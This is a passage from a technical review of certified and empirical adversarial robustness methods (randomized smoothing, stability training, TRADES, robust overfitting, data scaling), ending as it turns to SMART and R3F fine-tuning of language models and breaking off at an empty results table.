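Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the largest anyone can guarantee from the vote shares alone. For any longer perturbation, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed version changes its label.

With more than two classes, the full theorem also uses the share of the runner-up:

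R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If A gets 60% of the votes and no other class gets more than 10%, this formula gives a radius of 0.19 at σ = 0.25. The simpler formula treats the other 40% as if it all went to one class, and gives a radius of only 0.06. Most published results use the simpler formula because it requires only one estimate.

### From votes to a certified radius

The exact vote shares of a neural network are impossible to calculate, so the standard procedure estimates them:

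1. Choose σ and a failure rate, usually 0.001.
2. Label 100 noisy copies with f and note the most common class.
3. Label n fresh noisy copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count how many get that class.
4. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on the class's true share, usually with the Clopper–Pearson method. The bound is too high in at most 0.1% of such experiments.
5. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

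Step 3 needs fresh copies because reusing the first ones would overestimate the probability of a class that won the first vote partly by luck. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is 0.9865, so the certified radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.55, instead of the 0.58 given by the raw fraction of 0.99.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001 to the power of 1/n. For 10,000 copies this is 0.99931, which caps the radius at 3.20σ.

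| Noisy copies | Lower bound if all agree | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Researchers usually report certified accuracy. At a radius r, this is the share of test pictures that the procedure labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Because the certified radius is capped, certified accuracy is zero beyond the cap, however good the network is.

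Predicting a label without a radius takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies and return the most common class only if its lead over the runner-up is too large to put down to chance. Otherwise they abstain. When only two classes receive votes, the winner needs at least 67 of the 100 at a failure rate of 0.001. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the procedure abstained on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

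### Why stability training suits this classifier

The guarantee depends on how consistently the base network labels noisy copies of a picture. At σ = 0.25, raising the share of copies assigned to the top class from 90% to 99% increases the radius from 0.32 to 0.58. Networks trained only on clean pictures do badly because noisy pictures are far from anything in their training data. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the base network was not trained on noise.

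Stability training penalises the disagreement between predictions that shortens the radius, while its label loss on the clean picture steers the predictions towards the right class. Noise augmentation also helps, but it pushes the prediction for each noisy copy towards the label separately. With either method, the training noise should have the same σ as the test noise.

The consistency loss is still only a proxy for the vote. If noise lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.6 in a two-class network, the KL divergence is 0.23, although the noisy copy still votes for "cat". The loss therefore also penalizes changes that don't affect the radius.

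### The earlier bound of Li and colleagues

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* was the first work to combine stability training with a guarantee of this kind. Its proof uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures related to the KL divergence, with one measure for each number a > 1. Between the noisy copies of x and those of x + δ, this divergence is a‖δ‖²/(2σ²), and running a classifier on the copies can't increase it. For the top class to change, the divergence between the two sets of votes must be at least

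−ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M), where M = (½p₁^(1−a) + ½p₂^(1−a))^(1/(1−a))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two largest vote shares. As long as δ is too short to produce that much divergence, the label can't change. Solving for the length of δ gives the radius

L = σ · √(−(2/a) · ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M))

with a chosen to make L as large as possible. For σ = 0.25 and shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the best a is about 1.4 and L is 0.48, compared with 0.58 from the later theorem. The bound of Lecuyer and colleagues is less than half of L when the two shares are far apart.

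On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 65.6% of test pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, with 80.5% clean accuracy. The best competing method, a cascade of several networks by Wong and colleagues, certified 58.7% with 68.8% clean accuracy. On handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, the cascade certified more pictures (74.6% against 69.0%), but its clean accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 98.9% for Li and colleagues' method. Li and colleagues' paper also reports a certified accuracy of 51% for the digits at the shorter radius of 1.4 with σ = 0.7, so the 69.0% must come from a different noise level or one of the figures is wrong.

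Li and colleagues found that stability training raised certified accuracy considerably, and later cited this result as evidence that stability training works better than noise augmentation. But they describe the baseline only as a network without stability training. If that network wasn't trained on noise at all, the comparison doesn't show which of the two methods is better.

### Noise augmentation against stability training

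In a more controlled comparison, Carmon and colleagues trained ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with noise augmentation and with stability training, using σ = 0.25 and the same settings for both. Replacing noise augmentation with stability training lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points but raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by 13 points. With a larger network, Wide ResNet 28-10, noise augmentation did better at radii below 0.25 and stability training at larger radii.

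Stability training therefore leads the network to classify fewer pictures correctly but gives more of them a large radius. The size of this trade-off depends on the weight β of the consistency loss. Carmon and colleagues used β = 6 throughout and didn't tune it. Noise augmentation has no such weight. A smaller β might recover some of the clean accuracy, and part of the gain at 0.5 may come from the large weight rather than the form of the loss.

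The larger network also gave an ℓ∞ guarantee, because an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10. It certified 58.6% of pictures at that radius after training only on labelled data. The best single network of Wong and colleagues, trained specifically for ℓ∞ perturbations, certified 53.9% and had a clean accuracy almost 10 points lower.

### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

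Salman and colleagues (2019) combined both kinds of perturbation in a method called SmoothAdv. It runs a worst-case search, but against the smoothed classifier instead of the base network. The search looks for the δ that maximises

−ln[(1/m) · Σᵢ p_y(x + δ + rᵢ)]

where p_y is the probability of the true label and r₁ to rₘ are draws of Gaussian noise. The network then trains on noisy copies of x + δ. A perturbation that fools only one or two noisy copies hardly changes the average, so the search concentrates on perturbations that could swing the vote.

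Jeong and Shin's method, described earlier, avoids the search. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give its regulariser as

λ · average of KL(p̄‖p(x + r)) + η · H(p̄)

where p̄ is the average output over the noisy copies and H is the entropy. The first term makes the copies agree, and the second makes their average more confident. Take two noisy copies with outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Their average is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), the mean divergence is 0.022 and the entropy is 0.938. The two copies already agree fairly well, but an average of 0.6 for the top class leaves little margin, which is why the second term is useful.

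MACER, which also needs no attack, trains the network to increase the certified radius directly. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) collects published results for these methods on CIFAR-10 and adds its own. The table gives certified accuracy at four ℓ2 radii.

| Training of the base classifier | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
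|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation (Cohen and colleagues) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Consistency (Jeong and Shin) | 68.8% | 58.1% | 48.5% | 37.8% |
| MACER | 71.0% | 59.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| Denoiser, ordinary classifier | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Denoiser, classifier trained on worst-case noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

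SmoothAdv leads the methods without a denoiser at every radius. However, Salman and colleagues trained some of their networks on extra pictures, and this row may come from one of those. Without the extra pictures, the lead over Jeong and Shin's method, which takes much less computation, could be smaller. The entries within a row can also come from networks with different noise levels, so a single network may not achieve all four.

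The first row also casts some doubt on the 13-point gain from stability training. Carmon and colleagues report that their training settings added 2 to 3 points to the network of Cohen and colleagues, stability training then added 13 at a radius of 0.5, and the larger network added about 2 more. These gains would raise the original 43% to about 60%. But their final network certified only 58.6% at a radius of 0.435, and its accuracy at 0.5 can't be higher than that. The 13 points may include the gain from the new settings, in which case stability training itself added closer to 10.

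### Denoising before classification

The theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so f can consist of a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. In 2020, Salman and colleagues used this to apply smoothing to classifiers that had not been trained on noise. They got the best results by training the denoiser with a stability loss, which penalizes differences between the classifier's output on the denoised picture and its output on the clean one.

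Carlini and colleagues later replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The model's noise schedule has a step for almost every noise level, so the method picks the step that matches σ and removes all the noise in a single pass. This lets people build a certified classifier entirely from existing networks.

The denoiser sometimes removes the wrong noise. If e is the error in its estimate of the standardised noise, the classifier receives x + σe instead of x. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore fine-tune the classifier with a form of adversarial training. They draw random noise, change it by a gradient step that raises the label loss after denoising, and train on the result. At a radius of 0.25, this works about as well as fine-tuning on random noise, and at larger radii it works better (see the last two rows of the table).

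On ImageNet, the method of Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 74% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5, with 79% clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on random noise certified 68%, 59% and 49%. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had certified 49% at 0.5 and 37% at 1.0, so certified accuracy on ImageNet has since risen by 25 points at 0.5 and 27 at 1.0. The exact size of the newest gain is uncertain because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, which gives each figure a standard error of 4 to 5 points.

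Much of the progress comes from better base classifiers. Sun and colleagues certified 57.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 0.5 using a denoiser and a pretrained vision transformer, without fine-tuning. Hedayatnia and colleagues list 45.2% for the same approach with ResNet-110.

### Choosing the noise level

For a fixed vote share, the radius grows in proportion to σ. But stronger noise hides more of the picture, so the vote share falls. Sun and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with the vision transformer and 10,000 noisy copies per picture.

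| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

At a radius of 1.0, σ = 0.25 scores zero because the largest radius it can guarantee with 10,000 noisy copies is 0.80. No noise level is best at every radius, so a user should decide what size of perturbation matters before comparing noise levels at that radius. On these figures, σ = 1.0 is worth its large loss of accuracy only for radii above about 1.5.

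Sun and colleagues let σ vary from picture to picture. This complicates the guarantee, because an attacker could change the picture in a way that also changes σ. They proved that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region. To ensure this, a second smoothed classifier chooses σ and certifies its own choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii, and their failure rates add.

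The reported gains in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 15.6% to 20.0% at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, are relative to an earlier method with variable noise, not percentage points over a fixed σ. At a radius of 0.5, the new method has a certified accuracy of 45.3%, compared with 57.0% for a fixed σ of 0.25. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 also does better than the new method, by between 1 and 4 points at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The new method suits a user who needs some protection over a wide range of perturbation sizes, but a fixed σ is better for a single known radius.

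### The cost of the vote

Certifying one picture takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the network, one for each noisy copy of the picture. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and needed 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 copies, a denoiser and a much larger classifier. On a newer processor, they needed 14 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture, or 23 seconds with variable noise.

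Lin and colleagues replace most of this work with a calculation. They run the network once, treat its internal features as linear around the picture, and derive an approximate distribution of the outputs under noise. They then sample from this distribution instead of the network, which was up to 494 times as fast on small devices. But the confidence bound is computed from these approximate samples, so by itself it accounts only for sampling error, not errors in the approximation. The paper gives a theoretical justification for its guarantee, which deserves close scrutiny because a linear approximation works best for weak noise. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves a CIFAR-10 picture an L2 distance of about 13.9, far outside the region where one would expect a network to be linear.

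Another way to avoid the vote is to build a network whose output can't change quickly. If the network's Lipschitz constant is K, moving a picture by a distance t changes a two-class score by at most K·t, so no perturbation shorter than the size of the score divided by K can change the label. For example, a score of 0.8 with K = 1 gives a radius of 0.8 after a single pass, with no noise and no failure rate.

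Such networks used to be small and fairly inaccurate. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters, using layers that preserve distances. It reports up to 8% higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than earlier networks of this kind at a radius of 1. Unlike smoothing, this approach requires a special architecture, so it can't use an existing classifier.

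### Weak guarantees for ℓ∞ attacks

Gaussian smoothing protects equally in every direction, which suits ℓ2 perturbations but not ℓ∞ ones. Covering the standard CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 1.74. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the best fixed noise level certified 7.3% of pictures at a radius of 1.75, and their fine-tuned method with variable noise certified 8.8%. Adversarially trained networks reach about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget. That figure isn't a guarantee, but the gap is large enough that smoothing is of little use against ℓ∞ attacks of this size.

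The problem is worse on larger pictures if the ℓ2 radius stays the same. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.33/255, a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution pictures can tolerate more noise. For example, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter while leaving most of the content visible. At best, σ and the ℓ2 radius can both grow fourfold when a picture becomes four times as wide and as high, which keeps the ℓ∞ guarantee the same.

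### What the guarantee covers

The certified radius applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the guarantee doesn't hold if an engineer trains a network for smoothing but deploys it without the noise and the vote. Li and colleagues found that their classifier was vulnerable without the added noise.

The guarantee is that the label won't change, but the label may still be wrong. A network that labels every picture "cat" gets the largest certified radius the procedure can return. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correctly labelled pictures. When a new picture's true label is unknown, a certificate doesn't show that the network labelled it correctly.

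A certificate is still useful when an attacker may already have altered the picture. If the received picture has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the original lies within the radius and would have received the same label. But the attacker may have moved the picture to a place where the vote is close, in which case the procedure abstains or returns a small radius. An attacker who can't cause a wrong label may therefore still be able to prevent a prediction. A system that uses smoothing needs a plan for pictures on which it abstains, such as sending them to a person.

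## What each method costs in accuracy, computing and data

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy much more than stability training does. In the TRADES paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a large network, Wide ResNet 34-10, on CIFAR-10 with several losses and attacked each version using twenty-step PGD with perturbations of up to 0.031 in ℓ∞ norm. Following their theory, they split the error under attack into clean error and boundary error, which is the share of images the network misclassifies only under attack. Ordinary training gave a clean error of 4.7%.

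| Training | Clean error | Boundary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability training | 5.4% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
| PGD training | 12.7% | 40.3% | 53.0% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 11.4% | 39.5% | 50.9% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.1% | 28.3% | 43.4% |

Stability training lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point but left the network with almost no protection against PGD. TRADES with β = 6 lowered clean accuracy by about ten points, and the network classified more than half of the images correctly under PGD attack.

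Stability training reduces accuracy more when the noise is strong and is also added at test time. With noise of σ = 0.25, Carmon and colleagues' smoothed classifier labelled 77.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while an ordinary network of the same design reached 96.0%.

### Why robustness can lower clean accuracy

A perfect classifier would have neither error, so the split doesn't prove that the two conflict. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which they must conflict. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (1 or −1) 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

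With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time, but the average of all the weak features does so 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on them. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the weak features to the mean of the wrong class, so that their average is right only 0.1% of the time. This attacker can't reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses it alone is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

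No classifier can escape this trade-off. If its clean error is e, its robust accuracy is at most 19e. The argument has three steps:

1. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong label and the weak ones to the right label.
2. The attack makes the other 95% look the same, except that now the strong feature is right and the weak ones are wrong.
3. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so whenever it is right about such an input in one group, it is wrong in the other. A clean error of e allows mistakes on at most e/0.05 of the first group, so the classifier is right on at most that share of the second. Multiplying by 0.95 gives 19e.

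A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

Random noise creates no such conflict here, because it largely cancels out in the average, as it did for the faint pattern spread over a whole picture. With σ = 0.25 on every feature, the average of the weak features still predicts the label 99.8% of the time, so training on this noise doesn't push a network to stop using them. This fits the first row of the table, where stability training kept nearly all of its clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness.

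### Whether the loss is unavoidable

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that standard image datasets don't contain such a conflict. If pictures of different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust, and the researchers found that the classes in common datasets are separated by at least that much. On this view, the loss of accuracy comes from imperfect training. But a gap between classes in a dataset doesn't guarantee a gap between all possible pictures of those classes. Bartoldson and colleagues found perturbations of at most 8/255 that changed what a CIFAR-10 picture showed.

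When Tsipras and colleagues trained on only a small part of a dataset, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. With more training pictures, the ordinary network had higher clean accuracy than the robust one.

Training on extra pictures can narrow the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training. When Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled pictures to CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of adversarial training rose from 84.5% to 89.7%, while that of ordinary training rose only 0.4 points, to 96.4%. The gap fell from 11.5 points to 6.7.

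Training a robust network to match an accurate ordinary one may also help preserve accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* describes a version of TRADES that first trains an ordinary network and runs it on unlabelled pictures. The robust network then learns to match those outputs on both the clean and the attacked copies of the pictures, which keeps it close to a network that hasn't lost accuracy to robust training.

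Recent theory suggests that some loss can remain even with unlimited data. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, considers two classes that form Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best weights for clean inputs are Σ⁻¹μ. Under an ℓ2 attack, the best weights are

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ chosen so that τ · ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ equals the budget

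Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a second has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.05. The second is small but very reliable, so the best weights for clean inputs are 1 and 80. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.28, τ is 0.25 and the best weights are nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.79.

| Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | 99.998% | 9% |
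| Best under attack | 88% | 79% |

For Gaussian classes and an ℓ2 attacker, the formula also implies that noise augmentation and adversarial training give the same robustness and lose the same accuracy. Gaussian noise with variance τ changes the covariance of the inputs from Σ to Σ + τI, so training with noise of σ = √τ (0.5 in this example) gives exactly the same weights as training against the worst-case attack. The two methods differ for an ℓ∞ attacker, as the example of Tsipras and colleagues shows, and they need not match for nonlinear networks.

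### Computing time

Carmon and colleagues trained Wide ResNet 28-10 with both methods, using the same type of graphics processor (GPU) and the same batch size. Adversarial training with the TRADES loss took 28 hours on four GPUs for 39,000 steps, or about 10.3 GPU-seconds per step. Stability training took 40 hours on two GPUs for 156,000 steps, or about 1.8 GPU-seconds per step. Each adversarial step therefore used about 5.6 times as much GPU time.

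Most of this difference comes from how many times each method runs the network. A forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass computes gradients.

| Method | Forward passes per step | Backward passes per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training or noise augmentation | 1 | 1 |
| Stability training | 2 | 2 |
| FGSM training | 2 | 2 |
| PGD training, ten search steps | 11 | 11 |
| TRADES, ten search steps | 13 | 12 |

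Each search step takes one forward and one backward pass. TRADES also computes the clean output once as the target for the search, then uses both the clean and the perturbed picture to update the weights. That makes 25 passes, 6.25 times the four that stability training uses. The measured ratio is a little lower, probably because the backward passes in the search compute gradients only for the picture, not the weights.

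FGSM training needs as many passes as stability training. A user who wants protection from attackers can therefore use adversarial training with about the same computation per step, but has to watch for catastrophic overfitting.

Carmon and colleagues used 112 GPU-hours for adversarial training and 80 for stability training. These totals are closer than the computing time per step would suggest, because they ran stability training for four times as many steps. They had limited the adversarial run because it required so much computation. At the same speed, adversarial training would have taken about 450 GPU-hours to match the 156,000 steps of stability training.

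Testing then cancelled the remaining saving in GPU time. The PGD attack on the test set took 30 minutes on four GPUs, while certifying the smoothed classifier took 19 hours on two. Including testing, the adversarial network took 114 GPU-hours and the certified one 118. A user who trains for stability but doesn't need a certificate can skip the certification.

One way to reduce the computing that adversarial training requires is to do it once and reuse the model on new tasks. Kumano proves that a simplified transformer, trained adversarially on many Gaussian tasks, can approach the best possible robust accuracy on a new task after seeing only clean labelled examples of it, with no change to its weights. A transformer trained in the ordinary way can't do this, even with unlimited data. Robust prediction needs more examples than ordinary prediction to reach the same excess error, so this approach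 saves some computing but needs more data. The proof covers Gaussian classes and linear attention, and it isn't known whether the result holds for photographs.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving, or at least don't get worse, when training continues for a long time, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks do get worse. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and lowered the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs (passes through the training set). Robust accuracy on test pictures peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling.

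They saw the same decline on other datasets, including SVHN, a set of house number photos. The table gives robust accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks.

| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

With an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the decline was smaller, from 71.6% to 68.9%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curve but lowered its peak and didn't prevent the decline. Larger networks had higher peaks but also declined.

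In the training curves of Carmon and colleagues, clean accuracy kept rising slowly while robust accuracy fell, so tracking clean accuracy alone would not reveal the decline. Regular PGD checks are therefore needed here too, as they are for detecting catastrophic overfitting.

The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to choose the weights for a ResNet-18. Those weights had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best weights from any epoch. A small validation set is therefore enough, and there is no need to choose the weights on the test set, which would slightly overstate robust accuracy.

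No other remedy did better when used alone. Cutout, which blanks out part of each training picture, ended at 51.2%. Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, ended at 50.9%. Penalties on large weights ended at 47.0% or lower.

Early stopping also complicates older comparisons between losses. If a new loss beats a fully trained PGD baseline, its whole lead may come from when training stopped. The published TRADES result of 56.6% came from weights saved soon after the first reduction in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the same kind of attack, slightly above the published TRADES result. The 56.6% and 57.7% figures both come from weights chosen on the test set, so the comparison is fair, but both figures are slightly inflated.

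Carmon and colleagues saw robust overfitting in adversarial training but not in stability training. Training the stability network for 200 or 400 epochs instead of 100 made it neither better nor worse. Extra epochs therefore waste computing time in stability training, and in adversarial training they can also make the network less robust. Training on noise can still generalise poorly, as the noise-trained network of Ford and colleagues did far worse on noisy test pictures than on noisy training pictures.

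### What unlabelled pictures add

One explanation for robust overfitting is that robustness takes more data to learn. Carmon and colleagues study this in a model with two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier whose weights are the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. With few examples, every weight contains a small random error. These errors largely cancel on clean inputs, but they add up under an ℓ∞ attack, which exploits the absolute size of every weight. In this model, the ratio of examples needed for robustness to examples needed for modest clean accuracy grows with the square root of the number of features.

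Carmon and colleagues prove that the extra examples don't need labels. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled pictures.
3. Train a new network on all the pictures with a robust loss, either TRADES or stability training.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They first removed near-copies of test pictures, then used a classifier to choose pictures that looked like the ten classes.

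| Training and score | Labelled pictures only | With 500,000 unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, clean accuracy | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Adversarial, accuracy under PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.1% | 62.5% |
| Stability, clean accuracy when smoothed | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| Stability, certified accuracy at ℓ∞ 2/255 | 58.6% | 63.8% |

The 62.5% and 63.8% figures aren't comparable, because the first is accuracy under one attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, and the second is accuracy guaranteed only for perturbations of up to 2/255.

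The 8.4-point gain for adversarial training doesn't isolate the effect of data either, because the 54.1% baseline used early stopping and the settings from the TRADES paper. With the settings of the 62.5% network, the baseline overfitted and reached only 50.8%. Part of the extra pictures' value came from preventing this overfitting. Rice and colleagues also found that unlabelled pictures were the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping alone, reaching 59.8% with ResNet-18. But robust accuracy still fluctuated from epoch to epoch, so it remained important to choose which epoch's weights to keep.

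Extra training images improved robustness almost as much without labels as with them. On SVHN, adding 531,000 images to adversarial training raised robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 from 75.3% to 86.0% without labels and to 86.4% with them. For stability training, the extra images raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 from 65.0% to 69.7% without labels and to 70.0% with them.

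The labels from step 2 still matter. A consistency loss can use unlabelled pictures directly, as virtual adversarial training does, but this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 56.5%. Carmon and colleagues suggest that the ordinary classifier's labels were accurate enough to train the network better than its own changing predictions could. With either method, stronger data augmentation did not make up for a lack of new pictures.

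Stability training is more sensitive to irrelevant pictures than adversarial training is. Carmon and colleagues replaced part of the extra data with random pictures, few of which showed any of the ten classes, and trained a smaller network. When none or 20% of the extra pictures were relevant, stability training did worse than with no extra pictures. Adversarial training did no worse, though it gained almost nothing when none were relevant. Both methods benefited when half the pictures were relevant, and at 80% they did about as well as with the original extra data. An engineer who collects pictures from the web for stability training should therefore filter them first.

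Each added picture also helps less as the collection grows. The first 100,000 pictures gave about half the gain of all 500,000. Carmon and colleagues warn against extrapolating this trend, because they hadn't tuned training for each amount of data and a larger network might make better use of more pictures.

### Larger networks and synthetic pictures

Researchers have since used much more computing power and data. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best ℓ∞ robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. They fitted scaling laws, which predict accuracy from computation, and found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the best results exactly, which suggests that those results depend on small details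 of the set-up.

Bartoldson and colleagues included data quality in their scaling laws. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic pictures from three image generators, which they ran for 5 to 20 steps. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when the generated pictures are better. Each network trained on each synthetic picture only once, so the laws describe the value of new pictures rather than of more training on old ones.

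The quality of synthetic pictures matters as well as their quantity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarizes the finding that better pictures make adversarial training use computation more efficiently, while poor ones limit what scaling can achieve. Even with good pictures, the predicted ceiling for CIFAR-10 remains near 90%.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports a similar pattern for networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by less than the one before, and accuracy levelled off when training ran longer on the same data. Adding images generated by a diffusion model helped, but the gains eventually faded if the network stayed the same size, possibly in part because the generated images were of lower quality.

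A method that trains on synthetic pictures can also depend on many more pictures than those it trains on. The same paper describes earlier work that reached 78.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a million pictures from a diffusion model. To filter those pictures, the researchers used a network trained on 940 million images, nearly 20,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 provides for training. A comparison of how much data two methods need should include the pictures used to train the generator and the filter.

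## Using the two methods on language models

Pixel values in an image can change by tiny amounts, but tokens in text can't. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads, and they come from a fixed vocabulary. Replacing a single token can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The worst change is also hard to find because there are so many possibilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt.

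Researchers therefore usually perturb numbers inside the model. Its first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that later layers process. Suppose "good" has the embedding (0.8, 0.1) and "great" has (0.7, 0.3). Adding (0.02, −0.01) to the embedding of "good" gives (0.82, 0.09), which isn't the embedding of any word. The model can still process it, and researchers can use gradients to find which small change would do the most harm. They can perturb hidden activations, the numbers that pass between later layers, in the same way. They can also reword the whole prompt while keeping the request the same.

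Researchers can still compare random and worst-case word changes if everything else matches. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) ensures this with a control text. Wherever a gradient-guided attack replaces a word, the control has a random word in the same position, so the two texts differ only in the choice of replacement words.

### SMART and R3F

The closest comparison of the two methods on text concerns fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on a large body of text learns a specific task. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, add a worst-case penalty to the ordinary task loss L:

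L + λ · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KLₛ(p(x), p(x + δ))

Here x is the input's embeddings, and KLₛ is the sum of the KL divergences in both orders. The penalty has the same form as in virtual adversarial training. SMART has a second penalty, which keeps the model's outputs close to those it would give with a running average of its earlier weights.

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, replace the search with a random draw z, from either a Gaussian or a uniform distribution. They call the result R3F:

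L + λ · KLₛ(p(x), p(x + z))

This is stability training on embeddings, with a symmetric divergence. Both groups fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large (356 million parameters) on GLUE, a collection of English sentence tasks. In MNLI and RTE, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, in QQP and MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question. CoLA tests grammar and SST-2 tests sentiment. The table gives the best score and then the median of ten runs, as Aghajanyan and colleagues report them. Scores are percentage accuracy, except for CoLA, which uses a correlation multiplied by 100.

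| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART | R3F |
|---|---|---|---|
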